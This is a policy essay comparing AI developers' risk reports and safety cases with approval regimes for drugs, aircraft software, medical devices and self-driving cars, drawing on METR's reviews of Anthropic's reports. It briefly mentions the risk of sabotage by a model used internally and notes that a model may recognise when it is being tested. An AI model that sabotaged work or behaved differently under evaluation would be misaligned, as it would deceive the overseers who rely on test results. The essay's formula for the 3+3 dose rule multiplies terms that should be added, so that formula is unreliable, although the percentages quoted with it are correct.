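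METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's claim in February that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. This criticism doesn't imply that the risk was high, because a poorly argued conclusion can still be true. In a safety case, though, an inadequate argument is a reason to refuse approval.

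By August, Anthropic was less sure of its own assessment. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models' abilities. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

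The policy attaches more consequences to capability thresholds than to descriptions of risk. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also counts if AI progress has doubled in speed, the doubling is plausibly due in large part to automated research, and further acceleration seems likely. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if effective computing power used to grow ninefold each year, it would now have to grow 81-fold. Crossing this threshold can make outside review compulsory and makes the commitments about competitors apply, even if everyone still calls the risk low.

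Reviewers' access has improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's.

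As reviewers gained more access, they also saw more information that they could not share. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might have disagreed. This weakens Greenblatt's case for estimates as a way to share evidence.

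### An estimate and a permission

A published risk estimate informs people but does not by itself stop a developer from going ahead. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. That is a fair point about any promise a company makes to itself, but breaking a promise to pause is still more embarrassing than publishing a higher estimate and carrying on.

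Estimates can still influence decisions. Anthropic must show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who may object or resign, and governments can read the public version. Greenblatt's argument is strongest where nobody has the power to refuse a deployment. A safety case cannot stop the company then either, but everyone else can at least learn from an honest estimate how much risk they face.

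Where someone does have that power, the two approaches can lead to different decisions on the same facts. Suppose a company wants to let its staff use a new model that can access the code for training later models. Its experts are 90% sure that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.01%. They see a 10% chance that the model is misaligned in a way they have missed, which would raise the yearly chance to 2%. Their overall estimate is therefore about 0.2%. In a risk report, the company could call this "low", explain the benefits and go ahead.

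Suppose a regulator grades safety cases by deployment scope, and for this use requires 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below 0.1%. The company is only 90% confident, so the regulator refuses. The company might still get permission for a narrower use. If cutting off the model's access to training code would keep the risk below 0.1% even if the model were misaligned, the experts' doubt about its alignment would no longer weaken the claim.

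| Situation | Risk report under a policy like Anthropic's | Graded safety case with an outside regulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The estimate stays low, but confidence in it falls | The company reports the change and may carry on | The company loses permission for the riskiest uses until it has better evidence |
| The risk is high, but competitors have similar models | The company may go ahead if its board and trust approve | The regulator refuses, unless its rules allow for competition |
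| Nobody can make a convincing argument either way | The company publishes its evidence and best guess | The regulator refuses, and the public may learn little about the risk |

The first row resembles what happened in August, when Anthropic reported lower confidence while its staff were using Model 2 heavily. Anthropic had no plans to release the model, but that did little to limit the risk of sabotage, which Anthropic says comes mainly from internal use.

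A regulator could also make estimates binding, for example by forbidding any use whose estimated yearly risk exceeds 0.1%. Developers would then have to give numbers, because a rating such as "low" can't be compared with a numerical limit. They would also have a reason to keep their estimates just below the limit, which is the pressure on judgement Greenblatt wanted to avoid. A regulator could reduce that pressure by having outside reviewers make the estimate, provided the reviewers can see the evidence and do not depend on the developer for income.

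## How medicines regulators act on incomplete evidence

Medicines regulators let some patients use a drug before the evidence is complete, on the maker's promise to supply the rest. A graded safety case is a similar arrangement. It works only if the missing evidence arrives, and a company that already has permission to sell may be slow to finish a study that could end its sales. Regulators have made such decisions for over 30 years and researchers have counted the results, so there is a much longer record for drugs than for AI releases.

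### Trial phases and the "3+3" rule

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) controls the use of a new drug from the first human dose and stages access to it, with more patients usually receiving the drug in each phase. Phase 1 typically involves 20 to 100 people and is mainly a search for a safe dose. In phase 2, researchers give the drug to perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The FDA then decides whether the company may sell it.

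Cancer researchers often use a rule called "3+3" to choose the dose in phase 1 trials. They give three patients a low dose and spend several weeks watching for dose-limiting toxicity, a side effect too severe to accept.

- If none of the three has one, the next three patients get a higher dose.
- If one has, three more patients get the same dose. The researchers move up only if all three of the new patients are free of it.
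- If two or more patients at any dose have one, the researchers stop, and the dose below becomes the maximum tolerated dose.

Suppose all three patients do well on 50 mg. One of the first three on 100 mg has a severe reaction but the next three do not, so the researchers move to 200 mg, where two of three patients have severe reactions. The researchers have used twelve patients to find that the maximum tolerated dose is 100 mg.

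If a dose causes severe reactions in a fraction *p* of patients, the chance that the researchers go on to a higher one is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

A dose passes if none of the first three patients has a reaction, or if exactly one does and the next three do not. The chance of passing is 91% for a dose that harms one in ten patients, 49% for one that harms three in ten and 17% for one that harms half. The rule is therefore quite error-prone, but a mistake exposes only a few more people before the researchers look again.

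Six patients are too few to reveal rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in a hundred, the chance that at least one of the six will have it is about 6%.

The rule also finds the highest dose that patients tolerate, which may not be the best one. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) explains that choosing the highest tolerated dose made sense for older chemotherapy, whose benefits and side effects rose together. With newer targeted drugs, a higher dose may add side effects without working better. After the lung cancer drug sotorasib reached the market in 2021, the FDA asked its maker to investigate lower doses.

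### Approval before the evidence is complete

Regulators can also relax or restrict the final permission to sell. The main routes differ in what evidence the regulator accepts and what limits apply to the permission.

| Route | What the regulator accepts | What limits the permission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US accelerated approval | An effect on a surrogate measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients | The maker owes a confirmatory study, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the study fails or the maker neglects it |
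| EU conditional authorisation | Less complete data than usual, if patients have an unmet need and the benefit of having the drug now outweighs the risk from the missing data | The authorisation lasts one year, and the maker must apply to renew it |
| US emergency use authorisation | Reason to believe that the product may be effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks | The permission depends on an official declaration of emergency, and the FDA can revoke it sooner |
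| Restricted distribution | Evidence of benefit, alongside a serious risk that the maker can control by limiting who gets the drug | Only approved prescribers, pharmacies or patients can take part |

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992 because AIDS patients were dying while they waited for long trials to finish. A good surrogate must predict how a patient's health will change when treatment changes the surrogate, not just correlate with health. Relying on a surrogate can go wrong, as it did with olaparib. The FDA gave olaparib accelerated approval for some ovarian cancers in 2014 based on a surrogate, tumour shrinkage, in a study of 137 patients with no comparison group. A confirmatory study then randomly assigned 266 patients to olaparib or chemotherapy. Survival was worse with olaparib, and the maker later withdrew it for that use, according to *Assessment of Objective Response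 Rate by Investigator vs. Blinded Independent Central Review*.

A European conditional authorisation must be renewed every year, while an American accelerated approval continues until the FDA or the maker acts to end it. Annual renewal gives European regulators an occasion to ask about overdue studies, although they may still hesitate to withdraw a drug that patients rely on.

Regulators can grant and revoke emergency authorisations much faster. In March 2020 the FDA authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for some hospital patients with COVID-19, and in June it revoked the authorisation after trials found no benefit. The evidence took eleven weeks to arrive because large trials were already recruiting, hospitals had plenty of patients, and researchers needed to follow each patient for only about a month.

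Of these routes, restricted distribution is the most similar to limiting the scope of an AI model's deployment. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies around 1960. In 1998 the FDA approved it for a complication of leprosy, but only registered doctors and pharmacies could supply it, and women who could become pregnant had to use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests. The danger was well known, so the FDA designed the restrictions to prevent exposure during pregnancy. Ordinary approval restricts use much less, since American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for conditions it wasn't approved for.

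### Whether the promised studies arrive

In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024), Liu, Kesselheim and their colleagues used FDA data, trial registries, company announcements and journal articles to trace what happened to cancer drugs after accelerated approval. AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) gives the main results. The FDA granted 129 of these approvals between 2013 and 2023, each for one use of a drug, so a drug may have several. Forty-six dated from 2013 to 2017, so the researchers could follow them for more than five years.

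After a median of 6.3 years, the FDA had converted 29 of the 46 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs to regular approval, ten had been withdrawn, and seven were still awaiting results. Trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20. Figures in Inside Precision Medicine's *Most cancer drugs granted accelerated approval do not improve survival* imply that all 20 were among the conversions, so the FDA had also converted nine without evidence of either benefit.

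Most of the overdue evidence arrived, but the studies often measured an outcome that was easier to show than the one patients care about. Of the 48 conversions between 2013 and 2023, the FDA based 19 on longer survival. It based 28 on another surrogate, which was the time before the cancer grew or spread in 21 cases and tumour response in seven. It made the remaining conversion despite a negative confirmatory study. Edward Cliff, the study's senior author, warned that the FDA gives up much of its leverage when it converts an approval, because it then has a harder time getting further trials finished or withdrawing the drug.

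These figures may somewhat understate the drugs' benefits. Larger or longer studies might find a benefit, and patients in a comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer worsens, which hides some of the difference in survival. But a statistically significant gain can be too small for patients to notice.

A larger study suggests that regulators should insist that confirmatory studies be under way by the time of approval. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) examined 167 approvals granted between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 to regular approval, 31 had been withdrawn and 34 were still open. Withdrawal took a median of 3.8 years when the confirmatory study was already under way at approval, and 7.3 years when it was not. Nine of the 31 withdrawals happened because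 the confirmatory data never arrived.

The difference in timing is large, but it comes from only 31 withdrawals, and companies with promising drugs may start their studies sooner. Drugs with low scores for clinical benefit at approval also had more than four times the odds of withdrawal. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* also reports that the most beneficial drugs tended to complete their confirmatory studies soonest. A late study is therefore a warning about the drug, and a regulator that waits for one may be giving extra time to the products least likely to work.

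The advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research gives a more favourable account in *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*. It counted 344 accelerated approvals for all diseases up to the end of 2024, of which 189 had been converted to full approval, 45 had been withdrawn and 110 were still open. It points out that 87 of the open approvals were less than five years old, so many of their confirmatory studies may be on schedule. But the health department's inspector general found in 2022 that, of 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory studies, 35 had studies that had missed their original completion dates. For the lymphoma drug Folotyn, Kaltenboeck and colleagues expect confirmatory results in 2030, 21 years after approval. Its maker had no confirmatory study under way when the drug was approved in 2009, and recruitment became harder as Folotyn became part of standard care.

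Early access also did a lot of good. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated that it gave 178,708 patients in Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, about 76,000 more years of life in total, or five months each on average. Three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of the gain. Fewer than half of the patients received a drug for a use that extends survival, and 17% received one for a use that was later withdrawn. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion. The estimate depends on a survival model and on insurance records that do not always show why a patient took a drug. Where the reason was unclear, Naci and colleagues assumed the use that extends survival. A regulator that insisted on complete evidence would have spared many patients a useless treatment, but would have delayed three very good ones.

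### Makena, Aduhelm and slow corrections

The FDA gave Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, accelerated approval in 2011, before its benefit had been confirmed. In 2019, a confirmatory study of about 1,700 women found no benefit. The FDA proposed withdrawing the drug the next year, but the maker contested the decision, and Makena stayed on the market for another 30 months, until more than three years after the study.

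The dispute over Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, was about its original approval. Brain scans showed that the drug cleared a protein called amyloid, but its trials gave conflicting results on whether it slowed mental decline. The FDA's advisers voted against regular approval, but in June 2021 the agency granted accelerated approval, treating the loss of amyloid as a surrogate for slower decline. Three advisers resigned. Accelerated approval is supposed to cover the period before anyone has measured the real outcome, but Aduhelm's trials had already measured it, and the results had not been good enough.

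Medicare then refused to pay for Aduhelm outside approved studies, so an insurer was asking for evidence the regulator had not required. In 2024 the maker, Biogen, gave up the drug and ended the confirmatory study before it produced the evidence that was supposed to justify the approval.

Regulators can also widen a drug's approval after a failed study. Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. In its confirmatory study, children who received it improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale, compared with 1.9 for those on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The FDA nevertheless granted regular approval for patients who could walk and extended accelerated approval to those who could not. After several patients died of liver failure, the agency demanded that shipments stop, bypassing its usual withdrawal process.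 After parents protested, the FDA let treatment resume for patients who could walk.

Money makes these corrections harder, because drug makers have a reason to keep selling. The inspector general estimated that Medicare and Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on drugs whose confirmatory studies were late. Patients who believed in those drugs also had a reason to object to their withdrawal.

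### The 2022 reform and what followed

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA power to require that a confirmatory study be under way before the agency grants accelerated approval. The FDA can set recruitment targets and deadlines, and makers must report progress about every 180 days, twice as often as before. If a maker does not pursue the study diligently, the FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw approval.

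The FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), draft guidance for companies, explains how the agency intends to use its power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval. A trial counts as under way if it has a realistic completion date, the company's progress and plans make timely completion likely, and some patients have enrolled. If recruitment would be especially difficult once the drug is on sale, the FDA may ask the company to finish recruiting before approval. The draft allows exceptions, mainly for some rare diseases and for trials that must wait for an event such as an outbreak.

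One early test of the policy was Forzinity, a drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States. The FDA granted accelerated approval in September 2025, although the maker had planned to pay for the confirmatory study by selling a voucher that it would receive only if the drug was approved. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the company had to begin recruiting in early 2026. A small company may be able to pay for the missing evidence only after approval, which makes it difficult to require that evidence first.

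The FDA has also tried to improve what it knows and publishes. In July 2025 it released more than 200 letters explaining why it had declined to approve drugs. BioCentury's *CDER Director George Tidmarsh’s biomarker comments, in his own words* (2025) reports that in October Tidmarsh, the head of the agency's drug centre, announced a review of past accelerated approvals to see how well the surrogates had matched patients' outcomes. In October 2026 the agency changed how it reviews drugs for rare diseases. *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026) quotes an analyst who thinks the new framework may make approvals less of a "guessing game" for investors.

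Withdrawals have probably become faster. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six withdrawn cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since. In the only contested case under the new procedure, the drug Pepaxto left the market seven months after the FDA proposed withdrawing it, compared with 11 months for an earlier cancer case and 30 for Makena. But the increase in withdrawals began before Congress passed the law, so the law cannot be the only cause. Confirmatory evidence can still take years to lead to a withdrawal. The technology vendor IntuitionLabs reports that Tazverik, which the FDA first approved in 2020, left the market in June 2026 after a safety signal in its confirmatory study.

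It is less clear whether the studies themselves finish sooner. According to one analysis that Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite, the average time to convert a cancer approval fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024, and Friends of Cancer Research also found a decline. But if researchers group drugs by year of approval and count only finished studies, recent conversions will look faster than they are, because a count that ends in 2024 includes a drug approved in 2022 only if its study took less than three years. AACR reports that among approvals from 2013 to 2017, which had longer to finish, the time to conversion rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years. Cancer studies typically take about three years to confirm a benefit, and the first approvals since the reform are only now that old.

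Some confirmatory studies may take longer partly because their deadlines are generous. The FDA allowed more than five years for 34.2% of the confirmatory studies examined in *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*. Chinese regulators did so for only 2.9%, though most of their reports gave no definite deadline. Companies can also avoid the requirement to run confirmatory studies by obtaining regular approval. Over two decades, most approvals of cancer drugs for adults were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses on surrogate evidence, according to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*.

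### How far the comparison with AI holds

When regulators grant accelerated approval, they mainly accept doubt about a drug's benefit. The patients are seriously ill, have few other options, and accept the risk for a chance of recovery. A safety case for an AI model must address doubt about harm, and a cyberattack or pandemic would mostly hurt people who never agreed to use the model. The history of drug approvals is therefore good evidence on whether companies keep their promises, but it does not justify accepting as much doubt about a catastrophe.

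Timing is another difficulty. A drug is a fixed molecule, so a four-year study still describes the product on sale when it finishes. Anthropic released three versions of Claude Fable in 2026, and evidence about one version may not apply to the next. However, an AI developer does not need to recruit patients and may collect millions of conversations in a day, so its studies could be much faster than medical studies if the harm in question appears in those conversations.

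Measuring harm and withdrawing the product are often harder for AI models than for drugs. In a drug trial, researchers know the dose, count the patients and compare them with similar people who did not get the drug. A model has no standard dose, and one customer may run thousands of copies for purposes nobody tested. If cyberattacks increased after a release, researchers would have no unexposed group for comparison, and the victims would not know which model the attackers had used. Stopping shipments of a drug protects people who have not yet taken it, but a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them.

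The lesson about surrogates carries over more directly. A score on capture-the-flag exercises is a surrogate for the ability to help with real attacks, and as with olaparib, the surrogate and the outcome can move in different directions. Unlike a tumour, a model may also recognise that it is being tested. AI developers could adapt the approach of Tidmarsh's review by checking how well the test scores of models released in earlier years predicted later incidents. The rarest and worst harms would provide too few incidents to compare, but fraud or ordinary hacking might provide enough.

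Like a drug company after approval, an AI company that has widened access has customers and revenue to protect, so a regulator has the most leverage before access widens. The figures from Tibau and colleagues support requiring the next study to be under way by then. They do not show that this would be enough, since three-quarters of the confirmatory studies in their resolved cases were already under way at approval.

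### Proposals for drug-style approval of AI

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called for an FDA-style system for AI in October 2026. In an interview reported in IT之家's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), he pointed out that a drug maker can't sell a new drug without first persuading the FDA, which costs around a billion dollars. He thinks AI companies should face at least that requirement. He is worried because companies already use AI to improve AI, and he guesses that the situation could be far worse within a year or two.

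Hinton's proposal resembles Stuart Russell's demand for proof of safety before release, and both are hard to apply to partially understood models. A drug company that spends a billion dollars knows roughly which trials the FDA wants. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent set of studies for a general-purpose model, so an AI company could spend as much and still not settle whether its model is safe.

*Certified Safe* (2024) supports approval regulation for frontier AI but recommends preparatory steps before a government applies it. It draws on work by Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist and historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell. They were more doubtful, arguing in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly. Regulators would struggle to define the product, because many companies may adapt and combine models after their developers release them. The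 harms are also deeply uncertain and can spread beyond the user. Carpenter and Ezell thought better testing methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, proposed in December 2026, would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys the most capable systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones. Requiring tests before use as well as before release has a precedent in medicine, where a company needs permission before the first volunteer takes a drug. This part of drug regulation is the most relevant to sabotage by a model, since a developer's own staff may use a model heavily for months before any customer does.

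Other writers prefer alternatives to a single approving agency. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) opposes a regulator under White House control. He points out that AI companies already have internal safety systems, and wants independent bodies to set standards and audit them. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, discusses a body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) prefers to apply existing laws in each industry. He finds it reasonable in principle to require tests of internal models before they are used to help build their successors, but asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model was safe enough.

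Recent events at the FDA give some support to Gadinis's concern about political control. In December 2026 the government again chose Sara Brenner as acting commissioner, and Gardner (2026) reports in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* that some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term. Even with stable leadership, the agency has sometimes overridden its own experts. In 2016 it approved Exondys 51, another drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, although patients in the trials produced less than 1% of the normal level of a muscle protein and key FDA staff had thought a benefit would require at least 10%. The maker still sells the drug and has not delivered the confirmatory data it owed.

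## How software regulators match evidence to consequences

Drug regulators can compare patients who took a drug with patients who didn't. Regulators of aircraft software cannot ask for a similar trial, because no practical test could confirm a target of one failure in a billion hours, as Butler and Finelli calculated. Instead, they mostly judge how the developer built and checked the software, and they demand more work where a failure would do more harm. Regulators of medical devices and self-driving cars grade other things, such as which changes a manufacturer may make later and where a product may operate.

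### Levels A to E in aircraft software

American, European and Canadian authorities approve the software on commercial aircraft mainly using DO-178C, a document completed in 2011. It is meant to provide confidence in proportion to how severe a failure would be, according to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025). It has five levels, each with a list of objectives, such as showing that the code meets its requirements. The objective counts and failure rates below come from Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*.

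| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Acceptable rate per flight hour | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | 1 in a billion | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | Every statement in the code |
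| D | Minor, such as a slightly heavier workload | May exceed 1 in 100,000 | 26 | No set share of the code |
| E | None | No limit | 0 | Nothing |

Engineers assign the level before anyone writes the software. They list the aircraft's functions and ask what would happen if each one stopped working or gave a wrong result. If both pilots' screens showed the wrong pitch in thick cloud, the aircraft could crash, so the software behind those screens is Level A. The software that plays films for passengers is usually Level E. The level depends on how bad a failure would be, not on how likely the software is to fail, since nobody can estimate that likelihood in advance.

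A backup can lower the required level. If a catastrophe would require two independently developed systems to fail together, the companion guidelines for aircraft design let the manufacturer build both to Level B, or one to Level A and the other to Level C. A two-legged argument relies on the same idea, and both approaches are weaker if the two teams share a mistaken specification.

The higher levels mainly require more thorough tests and more checking by people who did not write the code. *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (2024) describes the tests required at the top two levels. Suppose the software should deploy the thrust reversers, which slow a jet after landing, only if the wheels are on the ground *and* the pilot has pulled a lever, but the programmer types "or" by mistake. Two tests, one with both conditions true and one with both false, are enough for Level B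 because they make the decision come out each way. The faulty program passes both. For Level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. One of these tests has the lever pulled in the air, and the faulty program fails it by deploying the reversers. A decision with ten conditions can need as few as 11 such tests, compared with 1,024 to try every combination.

### Integrity levels in industrial control

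IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in factories, refineries and similar plants, starts from the amount of protection a hazard requires. Suppose pressure in a chemical reactor would rise dangerously once every ten years, and the company decides to tolerate an explosion once in 5,000 years. The automatic shutdown may then fail at most once in 500 times it has to act, or 0.2% of the time. The standard's four safety integrity levels (SILs) divide such targets into bands. SIL 2 covers failure probabilities between 0.1% and 1%, so this shutdown has to meet SIL 2.

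Functions that work continuously have targets per hour instead. The standard allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours at SIL 1, one in a million at SIL 2, one in ten million at SIL 3 and one in 100 million at SIL 4.

For a valve or a relay, engineers can compare the target with records of how often similar parts have broken. Software doesn't wear out but fails when an input reaches a mistake that was there from the start, and no comparable records exist for such mistakes. So for software the standard recommends methods that become more demanding at each level. For example, it highly recommends specifying the software's requirements mathematically at SIL 4 but doesn't recommend it at SIL 1. The 2010 edition also advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at any level above SIL 1.

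### What the extra work is worth

It is largely unknown whether this work delivers the target failure rates. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014) reports that, 22 years after the publication of DO-178C's predecessor, nobody had statistical evidence that it worked. There were no public figures for the defect rate of Level A software, or for any difference between the levels. As the table shows, the acceptable failure rate at Level A is a hundred times lower than at Level B, but Level A adds only two objectives and requires independent checks on 12 more. Nobody has measured whether these additions make software a hundred times more reliable.

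The accident record is more encouraging. In 2014 over 22,000 jets were in service, and investigators had not attributed the loss of any jet carrying passengers to a software failure. If each jet flew 3,000 hours a year, a fleet of that size would complete a billion hours in about 15 years. By the 3/*n* rule, a billion hours without such a loss would put an upper bound of about three per billion hours on the loss rate, far lower than any test programme could show.

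But pilots and backup systems deserve some of the credit. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* mentions a Boeing 777 that pitched suddenly after a unit supplying flight data failed. The pilot switched off the autopilot and landed normally. The record also leaves out accidents in which the software did what its specification required. When a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in 1993, the software held back the spoilers and thrust reversers because it had not yet registered that the aircraft was on the ground, and the aircraft ran off the runway. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software also followed a dangerous design. More tests of the code against its requirements would not have helped, because the requirements were wrong.

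Researchers have proposed ways to find out what DO-178C's objectives achieve. *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards* (2014) points out that the standard judges software by the process that produced it, and that a proof of its value would have to show that meeting the objectives makes the software correct. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* suggests two methods that are easier than such a proof. Certifiers could estimate how many of 100 systems that met a given group of objectives would ever fail from the kind of flaw those objectives address, or researchers could count how many systems in service have never failed that way.

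A level is therefore a sensible way to decide where to spend effort, but "Level A" is not a measured failure rate. The same would be true of grades for AI developers based on how many evaluations they ran or how many people reviewed the results. The case for such grades is weaker than the case for aviation's levels, because aviation has decades of service in which very few incidents seem to have come from software that failed to meet its requirements.

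### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

Developers normally have to repeat much of this work after they change a program. DO-178C makes an exception for what *Beyond Tradition* (2023) calls user-modifiable software, which an airline may change within set limits without the authority's review.

The FDA has a more elaborate version for medical devices that use AI. A maker ordinarily needs new permission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The December 2022 law that reformed accelerated approval also let makers submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the software and test the result, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again.

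The FDA gave an example in 2019, when it first proposed such plans. Software in an intensive care unit reads a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure and oxygen level, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it on hospital data to reduce false alarms without missing more real emergencies. If a new version passes the agreed tests, the maker can release it. If the maker then finds that the software can predict instability 15 minutes ahead, it must go back to the FDA before advertising this, because doctors might rely on the new claim in new ways.

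An AI developer could write a similar plan, promising to retrain a model only for stated purposes and to submit a new safety case if the model's score on hacking exercises rose above a fixed level. This would suit companies that release several versions a year. But the maker of the alarm has to recheck only two error rates after each change, whereas retraining a language model to improve one skill may alter its behaviour in areas nobody thought to retest.

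The FDA also tried grading companies instead of products. In 2017 it picked nine companies, including Apple, Roche and Samsung, for its Pre-Cert pilot. The agency would examine how well a company developed and monitored its software, and a company that did well could sell lower-risk products after a lighter review, or none. The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022. It concluded that it needed new legal powers to run such a scheme, and few products had been suitable for the trial. So the pilot didn't show whether well-run companies can be trusted with less scrutiny. The idea looks unpromising for frontier AI, because a company's good record with earlier models is limited evidence about a more capable model.

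### Permits for self-driving vehicles

Vehicle regulators grade permission by operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and times of day in which a vehicle is meant to drive itself. The first UN rules for automated lane-keeping, in force since 2021, covered motorway driving at up to 60 km/h. An amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h.

In California, a company needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test self-driving cars with a safety driver, another to test without one and a third to open the service to the public. A separate commission decides whether the company may charge fares. In June 2022 the commission let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides in parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles an hour and not in heavy rain or fog. In August 2023 the commission extended this permission to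 the whole city at all hours.

About a week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the department had Cruise halve its fleet. In October a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of another Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Three weeks later the department suspended Cruise's permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The department could shrink the service and then stop it because Cruise still controlled every car. But it relied on Cruise for the evidence, much as outside reviewers of AI models rely on the developers.

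California's proposed revision of these rules, published in April 2025, would require a safety case and, at each stage, at least 50,000 miles of testing for ordinary vehicles or 500,000 for heavy trucks. It would also let the department restrict a fleet's size, speed or area without suspending the whole permit. Under a separate state law in effect since July 2026, police can issue a formal notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, so the record of failures depends less on what the company reports.

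The minimum distances are useful for finding common faults but far too short to establish that a car rarely kills anyone. After 50,000 miles without a death, we can be 95% confident only that the car causes fewer than one death per 17,000 miles or so, while American drivers cause roughly one per 80 to 90 million miles. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with the same confidence, that it matches human drivers. The rest of the argument has to come from the safety case.

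In January 2026 a UN working party agreed on a draft global regulation for automated driving that takes the same approach. A manufacturer would have to present a safety case for its system, and authorities would audit how the company manages safety, test the vehicle on tracks and roads, and require reports on its performance in use. Authorities can judge such a case because everyone agrees that the product's function is to drive in a stated domain, and because a collision is easy to recognise.

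### Utah's acne pilot

Utah has applied several kinds of grading to one small AI service. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a year-long pilot in which its AI prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's appointment. State law normally requires a medical licence to do this. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes the state's rules only for the service described in the company's filed proposal, and any change to the proposal needs written approval. The company also may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm.

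According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the service is only for adults without severe acne, offers only treatments applied to the skin, and can choose only from preapproved treatment pathways. Doctors supervise it less closely as the number of patients grows. If no serious errors are found, the 3/*n* rule gives the limits in the last column.

| Patients | What a physician does | 95% limit on the rate of serious errors |
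| --- | --- | --- |
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it | 3% at the end of the stage |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards | 0.6% at the end of the stage |
| All later patients | Checks a sample every week | Depends on how many cases the physician has checked |

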